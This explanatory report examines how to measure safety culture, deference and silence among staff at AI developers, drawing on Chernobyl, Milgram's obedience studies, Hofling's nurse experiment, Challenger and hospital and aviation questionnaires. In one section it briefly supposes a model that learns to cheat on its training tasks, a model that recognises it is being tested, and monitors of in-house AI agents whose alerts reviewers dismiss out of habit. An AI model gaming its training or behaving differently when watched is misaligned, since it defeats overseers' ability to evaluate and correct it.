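# Measuring safety culture and deference to authority in AI developers before incidents

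## What is safety culture, and why measure it before an accident?

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it competes with other aims, such as speed or cost. The idea comes from nuclear power and has spread to aviation, chemicals, rail and medicine. It also applies to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because their staff make decisions that can affect many people outside the company. Staff may defer to their superiors, keep quiet about dangers, or carry on with a routine that no longer fits the situation. Board members, regulators and visiting assessors would like to know about this before anything goes wrong.

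### A term from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The staff were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could power the station's essential systems as it slowed down. Four months later, Soviet engineers explained the accident to foreign experts at a meeting in Vienna. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), placed the root cause in the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures.

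The hours before the explosion show what the group meant. The test seems to have received little attention as a safety question because it looked like an electrical matter with no effect on the reactor. Station staff went ahead without formal approval from the station's own safety group. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of thermal power, but when the operators could not reach that level, they ran the test at 200.

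The 1986 report left the new phrase "safety culture" open to interpretation. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same advisory group defined it as the combination of traits and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that puts the safety of a nuclear plant ahead of other aims and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". The group recognised that attitudes can't be observed directly, but held that they have visible effects an assessor can use to judge them. It also expected every plant to reply that it already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

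Among other things, the group wanted to find out whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. These two habits can conflict, but a plant needs both, because good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". The 1986 report also called for a senior member of the operating staff to hold complete authority over the safety of the plant, so obedience in itself cannot count as a symptom of poor safety culture. Deference to authority here means only that people give up or withhold their own judgement because a superior disagrees, or because they expect the superior to disagree. Routine adherence means carrying on with the usual procedure or schedule without asking whether it still fits.

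The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) corrected the advisory group's earlier account, noting that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. For instance, continuous running below 700 megawatts should have been banned but was not. The group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and now saw a deficient safety culture among designers and regulators as well as at the plant, though it still thought the operators had acted with very poor judgement. A safety culture questionnaire given only to control-room staff would have missed the deficiencies among designers and regulators.

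### Culture, climate and psychological safety

The related term "safety climate" is older. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980 with a study of 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers filled in a 40-item questionnaire about how much safe conduct counted where they worked, and those in the same company tended to agree with one another. Companies with higher average scores also tended to get higher marks from safety inspectors for their safety programmes. This is a respectable first result, but it relies on inspectors' opinions of the programmes rather than on accident counts.

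Safety climate is what staff say at a given time, usually in a questionnaire, about how their workplace treats safety. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) describes it as a snapshot of shared perceptions, whereas safety culture consists of the underlying assumptions and values that guide behaviour. People can report their perceptions fairly easily, but culture is harder to reach because the people who share it take much of it for granted.

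Researchers use the terms "safety culture" and "safety climate" inconsistently. Griffin and Curcuruto point out that many studies with "safety culture" in the title use questionnaires that measure climate, while Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, use "climate" for what the wider safety literature usually calls "culture". Researchers also still disagree about how the two concepts relate, and some treat climate as one component of culture, according to *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research*. The distinction matters for measurement because a high score on a questionnaire is good evidence about what people are willing to report, but only indirect evidence about what they will do when a safety concern conflicts with a launch date. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), a report by the National Academies, the leading US scientific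 advisory body, similarly states that surveys alone do not reliably assess beliefs that an organisation's members take for granted.

Psychological safety, a third and narrower idea, is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes or object without punishment or humiliation. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson developed the best-known scale for measuring it. A team can have psychological safety without a strong safety culture. Members of a research group may freely contradict their leader about methods, yet all agree that no safety concern justifies a delay. Conversely, some managers care a great deal about safety but punish errors so harshly that nobody admits to one. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* accordingly treats psychological safety as a separate link between the climate of a workplace and the willingness of its staff to speak up about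 hazards.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries, leaks or crashes. A leading indicator is meant to show, before harm occurs, that the risk is rising. Examples include overdue maintenance on a safety valve and a growing share of staff who say they would hesitate to stop a job.

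Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, finds the distinction between leading and lagging indicators "rather more problematic" than the one between personal safety and process safety. Timing is part of the reason. An accident can change what staff say about safety, just as the state of safety can lead to an accident, so Payne and colleagues compared safety climate in the chemical industry with incidents in both the year before and the year after. Answers to the same questionnaire can therefore reflect past incidents or help predict later ones.

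For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office in late 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. About a quarter replied. According to press accounts that the National Academies rely on, nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the agency makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure. The answers might have served as a warning if the agency had asked the question before the aircraft entered service. By 2019, they could only help explain what had gone wrong and perhaps help prevent another case.

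The other distinction is between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns injuries to individual workers, such as a fall from a ladder. Process safety concerns rare, large accidents, such as a refinery explosion or a reactor meltdown. The National Academies report that research links safety culture to accidents and injuries, but most of that research deals with personal safety, and the link to major accidents needs more study. This gap matters for AI companies, where few people get hurt at their desks and the harm to worry about is rare and large.

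Industries with major hazards nonetheless use such indicators routinely. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote a guide for them, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), to give senior managers more assurance that major risks are under control. The guide is for companies that already have a suitable safety management system and want to check that it works. In a young industry, an outsider would first have to verify that a company has such a system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Enhancing workplace safety* describes an assessment of research that found a "mixed and generally weak evidence base" for the use of leading indicators, and the foundation advises organisations to develop their own process for choosing them.

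### Why a clean record proves little

With evidence this weak, it is tempting to fall back on counting accidents. The trouble is arithmetical. Suppose that each trial (a flight, a year of running a reactor, the release of an AI model) carries the same probability *p* of an accident, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without any accident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest accident rate that a clean record leaves open, look for the *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

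(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials with no event, the true rate may be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting that reactors of the Chernobyl type had run for 100 reactor-years without any event that they considered a precursor of the accident. Unit 4, where the accident happened, had been the most successful unit of its type. With *n* = 100, the rule gives an upper limit of 3% per reactor per year. For the 15 such reactors that the Soviet Union had brought into operation, that is 15 × 0.03 = 0.45 accidents a year, or roughly one every two years. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the real rate, but they show that the clean record was compatible with a danger that no government would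 knowingly have accepted. To lower the limit to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the operators would have needed 30,000 clean reactor-years, or 2,000 years of running all 15 reactors.

The true position was worse than the formula suggests, because reactors of the same design share its flaws and so are not independent trials. The claim about precursors did not hold up either. By 1992 the advisory group could point to an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and a fuel failure at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 in 1982, both of which had exposed major weaknesses. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found that inserting the control rods, which are meant to shut the reactor down, could at first increase the reaction. These discoveries led to very limited changes or none, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. Counting disasters would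 have missed this information, because it came from near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and unheeded warnings.

AI companies have far fewer trials. If a developer has released ten frontier models without serious harm, the same calculation shows that the true rate could still be as high as about 26% per release. (The shortcut gives 30%, but it is too crude for so small an *n*.) Each new model is also more capable than the last, so the earlier releases are doubtful evidence about the next one.

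### Where judgement enters in an AI company

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, they run huge amounts of data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the network's internal numbers until it performs well. A large run can last months. Engineers do not write a model's abilities line by line, so staff have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and the tests leave gaps.

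An engineer watching a training run may see a reason to stop it, such as signs that the model has learned to score well on its training tasks by cheating. A pause would leave expensive chips idle and delay a date that senior people have announced. The engineer may think the run should stop but never ask, assuming that the head of research would refuse. The engineer has then deferred to authority without being given an order, and no record shows it.

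Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, but their results need interpretation. It may be unclear whether a score just below the danger threshold counts as a pass, or what a result means if the test was faulty or the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The person who writes the summary can ask for another round of testing or choose a reassuring sentence that a senior reader is hoping for.

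Automated monitors flag suspicious activity by AI models, including those working as agents inside the company, and a staff member decides whether to investigate. If most alerts turn out to be harmless, the reviewer gets used to closing them and may close a serious one out of habit. Deference to senior staff has little to do with this risk.

The people who approve a release base one decision on findings from many teams, often with a target date already in mind. They can weigh only the concerns that reach them. A junior tester's concern must be escalated, meaning passed up to someone with the authority to stop or change the work, and every manager along the way can soften it.

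Most instruments for studying such behaviour come from factories, reactors, hospitals and cockpits. A board or regulator thinking of borrowing one needs to know whether it measures deference or only general satisfaction with how management treats safety. They also need to know whether it can be used in an AI company, where teams may be small enough for a manager to guess who gave which answer, and where procedures can change with each new model. Finally, they need to know whether its results predict harm. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from other industries, though OpenAI's incident of July 2026 provides a case from AI.

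## Why do skilled people defer to a superior or a routine when they see a danger?

Suppose an AI company releases a model after a faulty safety test, and a tester could have caught the fault. The tester may have asked for a new test but given way because the head of research disagreed. Or the tester may have noticed the fault and told nobody. The tester may also have followed the usual checklist, which didn't cover this kind of fault, and never thought about it. Or the whole team may have been accepting slightly worse tests for a year, so that this one no longer looked faulty to anyone.

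Giving way to the head of research is deference to authority, telling nobody about the danger is employee silence, and working through the checklist without thinking is routine adherence. Normalisation of deviance is the team gradually accepting repeated departures from a safety standard because nothing bad has happened yet.

The model is released in every case, but each behaviour needs its own indicator. Minutes or messages may show an objection that a manager overruled. Silence leaves no such record, so an assessor has to ask the person who kept quiet. Asking does not help when a tester followed a routine and never saw a problem. A team whose standard has slipped will sincerely say that it meets its standards, so an assessor can detect the change only by comparing the current standard with the original one. A single combined score could stay flat if silence became more common while checklists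 improved.

### Obeying against one's own judgement

The best-known evidence on deference comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a basic version with 40 men who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man tested a "learner", who was an actor, on pairs of words. After every wrong answer he had to press a switch that seemed to give the learner an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. If he hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. All 40 men went at least that far, and 26 went to 450 volts, many of them sweating and trembling. Psychology students had predicted that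 about 1% of people would go to 450 volts.

People mispredict their own behavior as well as other people's. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) asked 40 other adults what they would do in the experiment, and none expected to reach 450 volts. Survey answers about standing up to a senior colleague therefore need an independent check.

The 1965 paper also tested what happens when colleagues rebel. Each participant sat with two other "teachers", both actors. One refused to go on after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 4 of 40 participants then went to the end. Of the 36 who stopped, 27 said they would have stopped even without the actors' example. But only 14 of 40 had stopped in the version without rebels, so about half of those 27 were probably wrong.

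Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought together the results of Milgram's many variations. Some of them appear below.

| Situation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| The experimenter stayed in the room and the participant could hear the learner through the wall | 25 of 40 |
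| The experimenter left, asking the participant to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Across 21 variations with 740 participants, 43.6% went to the end, so most people refused. The spread between variations matters more than the average, because similar people, recruited in much the same way, were very likely to obey in one arrangement and very unlikely to obey in another. This is a reason to measure working arrangements as well as personalities. The top row is the worrying one for an AI company, because hundreds of people contribute to a release and very few take the final step.

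### Why they obeyed

Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feel responsible. In *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students' experiences with compliance behaviours*, most students similarly said they had followed an instruction partly because they did not expect to be held responsible. The evidence from Milgram's own participants is weaker. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), which reviews the rival explanations, notes that fully obedient participants blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. They said this afterwards, though, and may have felt differently while giving the shocks.

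People may also defer because they find it embarrassing to refuse. In Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, participants feared that they would look "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. Some were sure that what they were doing was wrong but still could not openly refuse. The 2025 review cites an analysis by Künstler that sorted Milgram's variations by whether stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61% of participants went to the end in variations where stopping meant a clash, compared with 11.25% in the others. If this explanation is right, giving staff a way to halt work without confronting anyone may help a company more than telling them to be brave.

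Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's cause, the advancement of science, and believed they were doing something worthwhile. This explanation bears directly on companies with a strong sense of mission. Haslam and Reicher's evidence is that participants tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he gave that order only to the most reluctant participants, who had already balked at three milder requests. The 2025 review observes that the order also contradicted an assurance that participants could leave at any time.

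Direct tests of the shared-cause account have given mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, described an unpleasant online task to some people as neuroscience and to others as social science, expecting neuroscience to seem more like "real" science. The neuroscience group completed more of the task in two studies but not in a third. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, had participants send real, mildly painful shocks to another person. Those who identified more strongly with the experimenter disobeyed no less often than the rest. Yet participants in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* often explained that they had obeyed for the sake of science. This may have been their real motive or a flattering explanation they found afterwards.

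Skilled people may go along with a danger because they believe in the company's mission, though the evidence doesn't settle whether they do. An engineer who believes that the company must build advanced AI before a less careful rival does may agree to skip a test without feeling any pressure from above. If an assessor asked about fear of the boss, this engineer would truthfully report none. The assessor would have to ask what the engineer thinks the mission justifies.

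Researchers also disagree about what participants believed. According to the British Psychological Society, the sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined 91 interviews from straight after the experiments and found that most participants doubted that anyone had come to serious harm. Researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data reported in Scientific American that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. Both findings can be true, because a person can believe the shocks are real and still trust that Yale would not let anyone get badly hurt. Similarly, a junior engineer may assume that somebody more senior has checked that a release is safe.

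### Objecting and still going on

Milgram's division of people into obedient and disobedient hides the resistance of some who obeyed. Hollander listened to recordings of more than 100 sessions and identified six ways in which participants resisted. People who continued to the end of the experiment had used some of them too, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*. A measure of deference should distinguish colleagues who object and then comply from those who say nothing, because an objection gives the superior a chance to reconsider.

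An assessor who counts only refusals can also miss differences in how much people hesitate. The 2025 article reports a shortened experiment in which some participants taught the learner the material before testing him, while others only tested him. Of those who only tested, 90% pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had also taught, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experimenter had to prompt those who had taught significantly more often.

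Obeying a person is also different from following a procedure. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings against the five steps required for each shock. Participants who obeyed to the end broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, for example by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who later quit had broken it in 30.6% of theirs. Some of the gap may reflect timing, because violations grew more common as the protests got louder, and the quitters missed the later part of the session. None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure throughout. Staff at a company could likewise be very obedient to their managers while often breaking its safety rules.

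### The overdose that nurses did not question

Milgram's participants were new to their task, but in 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professionals at work. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, posing as a doctor they had never met. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10 mg. Hospital rules barred orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient received it. When 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital only read a description of the situation, 31 said they would refuse.

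Interviews afterwards suggested that deference only partly explains why 21 of the 22 nurses complied. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. They had failed to check it, which is closer to routine adherence. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused, so breaking the rule against telephone orders had become normal. The result therefore reflects three of the four behaviours. Encouraging staff to challenge doctors would do little to help nurses who don't check the dose.

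In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the drug. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the low compliance to the nurses' chance to discuss the order with others. This explanation is plausible and fits Milgram's result with rebellious peers, but the researchers changed the drug, the caller and the access to colleagues at once, so we can't tell from their study which change reduced compliance.

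More recent evidence falls between the two. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) ran simulated emergencies in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 hospital teams a wrong order about a heart drug. Half the teams followed it. Time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on routine. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* describes nurses who normally double-check orders in pairs but fall back on routine when the ward is busy. They also tend to conceal their errors.

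### What staff do not tell their bosses

Employees can stay silent about a concern without being ordered to. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled a time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light, for instance as a complainer, and of damaging relationships they valued. Many also thought that speaking up would make no difference. A guarantee against retaliation might help employees who are afraid, but those who expect nothing to happen need to see earlier concerns lead to a decision or a reasoned answer.

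James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at the beliefs behind such silence. They found that people carry unspoken rules about when it is unwise to speak, such as these:

- A boss will take criticism of current practice as personal criticism.
- It is wrong to raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- It is wrong to go over the boss's head.
- It is wrong to embarrass the boss in front of others.
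- Speaking up harms one's career.

People can bring these rules with them from earlier jobs, school or home. So a team may keep quiet even under a manager who has never punished anyone, and a measure of the manager's conduct alone would miss this. The rule about solid data seems especially harmful in AI development, where a safety concern may start as an odd line in a log that nobody can yet explain, and someone who waits for proof may not speak up until after the release. Fear of dismissal or of losing valuable company shares can strengthen the career rule.

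Research on silence relies largely on self-reports. These are poor evidence of how often silence leads to harm, because people are more likely to remember a concern they didn't raise if it turned out to matter. They are better evidence of why people stay silent, because only the respondents know their reasons.

### How a warning becomes normal: Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

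In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage in the years before the launch, and that this mattered more than the pressure on them at the end. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but they analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When later flights brought more damage, engineers and managers compared it each time with what they had already accepted, found a reason to think it tolerable, and recorded their decision through the proper channels. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules, although the obvious explanation is that managers broke them and engineers gave in.

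Such a drift can go unnoticed because each step is small. Suppose a review team accepts any result up to 10% worse than the last one it accepted. After ten reviews, the limit can grow by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, without any single step looking alarming. An auditor who checked whether the team had followed its procedure would find that it had, every time. To detect the drift, the auditor has to compare the latest result with the original limit.

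Vaughan's explanation still leaves a role for deference. On the evening before the launch, some engineers still thought it unsafe, and they stopped arguing once their managers had decided. But her explanation does change what should have been measured beforehand. An anonymous questionnaire in 1984 might have found few people at NASA or Thiokol who felt silenced about the O-rings, since most thought they had the problem under control.

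### When obedience is a virtue

After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers recognised that a safe plant needs staff who follow procedures strictly and also stop to think. In *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?*, Andrew Hale and David Borys (2013) describe two models of what safety rules are for. In the first, experts work out the one best way to do a job and write it down, workers are expected to comply, and a violation is a fault to eliminate. In the second, rules are never complete, because no author can foresee every situation. Skilled people adapt the rules to the situation, and a violation may show that a rule needs changing. Hale and Borys think an organisation needs something from both models and should keep revising its rules with the help of the people who use them.

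What an assessor counts as a bad sign depends on which model they use. For example, an engineer might skip a required evaluation because a new kind of AI model makes it meaningless, and run a better one instead. This is a violation under the compliance model but competent work under the other, provided that the engineer tells someone and the company updates the rule. Otherwise, other staff learn only that the evaluation is optional, and practice begins to drift.

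Hierarchy has similar mixed effects. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015) studied 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died. The researchers suggest that hierarchy helps a group coordinate but discourages junior members from reporting trouble. The pattern did not appear among solo climbers, which supports the idea that it comes from how groups work. However, the researchers inferred each expedition's climate from the values of its home country and had no record of who kept quiet.

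Members of emergency teams often see some value in rank. In *What Is Teamwork?*, 55.2% of staff on a team that resuscitates newborns said that having a hierarchy was important. But people can also defer to rank automatically. In the hospital exercises described in *In-situ simulations for COVID-19*, a senior doctor became the leader as soon as they came in, without anyone reassigning the roles, and the team became more flustered.

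Research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few serious accidents, offers a way to keep the benefits of hierarchy. In these organisations, decisions normally follow the chain of command, but when something unexpected happens they move to whoever knows most about the problem. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call this "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). On US aircraft carriers, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can halt operations on seeing a danger. Researchers chose these organisations for their good records and seldom compared them with similar ones that had failed, so the work shows that the arrangement can work, but not that it prevents accidents.

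It is hard to tell whether people are deferring to expertise or to rank. Hofling's nurses who noticed the overdose may have thought they were deferring to expertise, but all they knew about the caller was a title. In *Facing hierarchy*, a simulation in which a supervising doctor endorsed a wrong decision, two trainees deferred for different reasons. One cited the supervisor's clinical experience, and the other said that the supervisor was on the staff and the trainee was not. The problem is harder in an AI company, because the person who knows most about a new model may be the junior researcher who spent last week testing it.

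### What a deference score should count

A low deference score can therefore mean that staff think for themselves or that they ignore good instructions. To tell which, an assessor needs to measure separately how often staff follow a superior who is right and how often they follow one who is wrong.

Take three invented teams whose superiors are right 90% of the time.

| Team | Defers when superior is right | Defers when superior is wrong | Overall deference | Gap |
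|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60 points |

Overall deference for Team C is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. Ranking the teams by this figure would put B well ahead and C close to A, even though B rejects more than half of the good instructions it receives. The last column shows that only Team C's members respond to whether the superior is right.

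The hospital experiments tested only whether staff would defer to a wrong order. In one, 21 of 22 nurses did, in another 2 of 18 did, and in a third 24 of 48 teams did. The experiments did not test whether the nurses who refused an overdose would also have promptly carried out an urgent and correct order. A fair exercise would mix sound and unsound instructions without letting participants guess which kind to expect.

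Outside an exercise, people often cannot tell until later, if ever, who was right. An assessor can still record whether the person with the most direct knowledge spoke up and whether the superior addressed the concern. If the superior gave a good reason and the person then complied, nothing has gone wrong, though a simple count would include this as a case of deference.

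## How do questionnaires measure deference and silence?

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to ask a whole company about deference. It can also be used to ask people about silence, which leaves no record. But the established safety questionnaires also cover training, staffing, management and learning, and only a few of their items cover what happens when a junior person sees a senior one make a mistake.

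### What pilots and surgeons think of rank

The simplest approach is to ask people whether juniors should question seniors. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) surveyed 1,033 doctors and nurses from operating theatres and intensive care units in five countries, and compared them with more than 30,000 airline cockpit crew. About 97% of pilots and 94% of intensive care staff rejected the idea that junior team members should not question the decisions of senior ones, but only 55% of consultant surgeons did.

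Surgeons and pilots clearly held different views about rank, but it is less clear how differently they behaved. Airlines had trained their crews for years to speak up and to listen, so pilots knew which answer their employers approved of. Such answers can differ greatly from what people do. In Hofling's study, nearly all the nurses set out to obey an order that others said they would refuse.

People have less reason to invent an unflattering answer than a flattering one. If half the senior researchers at an AI company said that juniors should not question them, a board should probably believe it. A survey in which 97% said that juniors should be free to question them would mainly show that the researchers know which answer is considered good.

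### What five questionnaires ask

The hospital survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), now in version 2.0, has the most direct item on deference. It asks whether staff speak up when they "see someone with more authority doing something unsafe for patients". The 2024 report of AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* includes answers from more than 280,000 people at 445 US hospitals.

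In *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues tested version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 4,345 staff at 25 hospitals. Of those who gave a rating, 83% said that colleagues speak up about things that may harm patient care, but only 71% said colleagues speak up when the person at fault has more authority. The 12-point gap is a better sign of deference than either figure alone, because a generally happy workplace would raise both. The gap may still understate deference, because some people may have preferred not to answer. On the item about authority, 22% chose "does not apply or don't know", against 9% on the general item, though some of them may never have seen a senior colleague do anything unsafe.

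The authority item belongs to a four-item scale called Communication Openness, which has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely people's answers to the items in a scale go together. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but it doesn't show that they measure openness. Across the 25 hospitals, scores for Communication Openness had a correlation of 0.87 with scores for how fairly the hospital treats mistakes, and 0.85 with scores for support from supervisors. A hospital's result may therefore largely reflect what staff think of their managers in general.

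Bryan Sexton, who led the comparison of pilots and surgeons, later helped develop the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, another hospital survey. In its best-known item on silence, respondents say whether it is difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. In the Duke University technical report *Psychological Safety Culture Survey*, Sexton (2025) describes a shorter successor that keeps this item. Six of its eight items form a psychological safety scale with an alpha of 0.80. One of the six covers whether staff settle disagreements by "not who is right but what is best for the patient", which comes close to deference but does not mention rank. The survey does not distinguish silence towards a superior from silence towards a colleague.

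The most influential scale for psychological safety has the same gap. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, developed seven items and gave them to 427 people in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. They cover whether:

- the team holds mistakes against people
- members can bring up problems and tough issues
- people reject others for being different
- it is safe to take a risk
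- it is difficult to ask for help
- anyone would deliberately undermine a colleague
- the team values each member's skills.

The scale's alpha was 0.82. All seven items concern the respondent's own team, and none names a superior. A group of AI safety testers could therefore score very well because its members trust one another, and still never contradict the executive who sets the release date.

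*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, by Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), focuses on safety in physical work. Its 50 items cover seven areas, including how management treats safety and how far workers accept risk. NFA (2026), the Danish research centre that maintains the questionnaire, counts more than 140,000 respondents in over 950 studies and says that pilot tests in all the Nordic countries confirmed its reliability and validity. The item "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time" bears on normalisation of deviance, which the two psychological safety scales do not cover. The questionnaire is weaker on deference because its items on management are mostly about what managers do and hardly at all about whether anyone contradicts them.

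The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the broadest instrument of the five. A 2020 law requires the agency to assess the safety culture of its aviation safety staff every year through 2031. In *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey*, Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024) cut over 700 items from 13 existing instruments to 75, covering ten traits set out by the IAEA. Staff rate whether they feel free to stop work when uncertain, whether it is acceptable to challenge the way things are done, and whether leaders explain decisions that go against professional advice. They also rate whether people get timely feedback on their safety concerns, so the survey can detect unheeded warnings.

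The FAA survey's weakness is that nobody knows how well its items work together. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person only 20 of the 75 items, two chosen at random for each trait. Because nobody answered all 75, the researchers could not run the usual statistical checks, and they recommended that the next round give every respondent every item.

| Questionnaire | Deference | Silence | Routine adherence | Normalisation of deviance |
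|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital survey 2.0 | Direct item | Direct item | Indirect | Indirect |
| Duke's survey (2025) | Indirect | Direct item | None | None |
| Edmondson's scale | None | Indirect | None | None |
| NOSACQ-50 | Indirect | Indirect | None | Direct item on breaking rules |
| FAA survey (2024) | Indirect | Direct items | Direct item | Indirect |

No questionnaire in the table has direct items on all four behaviours. If an AI company used the questionnaires unchanged, three would give a usable measure of silence and only one would measure deference directly.

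### From answers to a team score

Researchers score each person by reversing the scores on negatively worded items and averaging all the items. On a seven-point scale, someone who answers 6 to "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" gets 8 − 6 = 2 for that item. The team's score is the average of its members' scores.

But an average can hide disagreement. Climate means a shared perception, so before reporting a team score, researchers check that the members do share one. A common measure is the index of within-group agreement:

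*r*_wg = 1 − *s*² / *σ*²_E

Here *s*² is the variance of the members' answers, and *σ*²_E is the variance to expect if people picked their answers at random. If all *A* answer options are equally likely, then

*σ*²_E = (*A*² − 1) / 12

For a five-point scale this is (25 − 1) / 12 = 2. Perfect agreement gives an *r*_wg of 1, and answers as scattered as random ones give 0. Take two invented teams that rate how freely they can question a senior researcher:

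| Team | Answers | Average | Variance | *r*_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.20 |

Both teams average 4, but only Team A passes the usual *r*_wg threshold of 0.70. Team B has no shared climate to report, but its answers can still be useful. If the 5s came from senior members and the 2 came from the junior tester who runs the evaluations, that disagreement is the most important thing in the data. An assessor should therefore investigate a team with a low *r*_wg rather than drop it.

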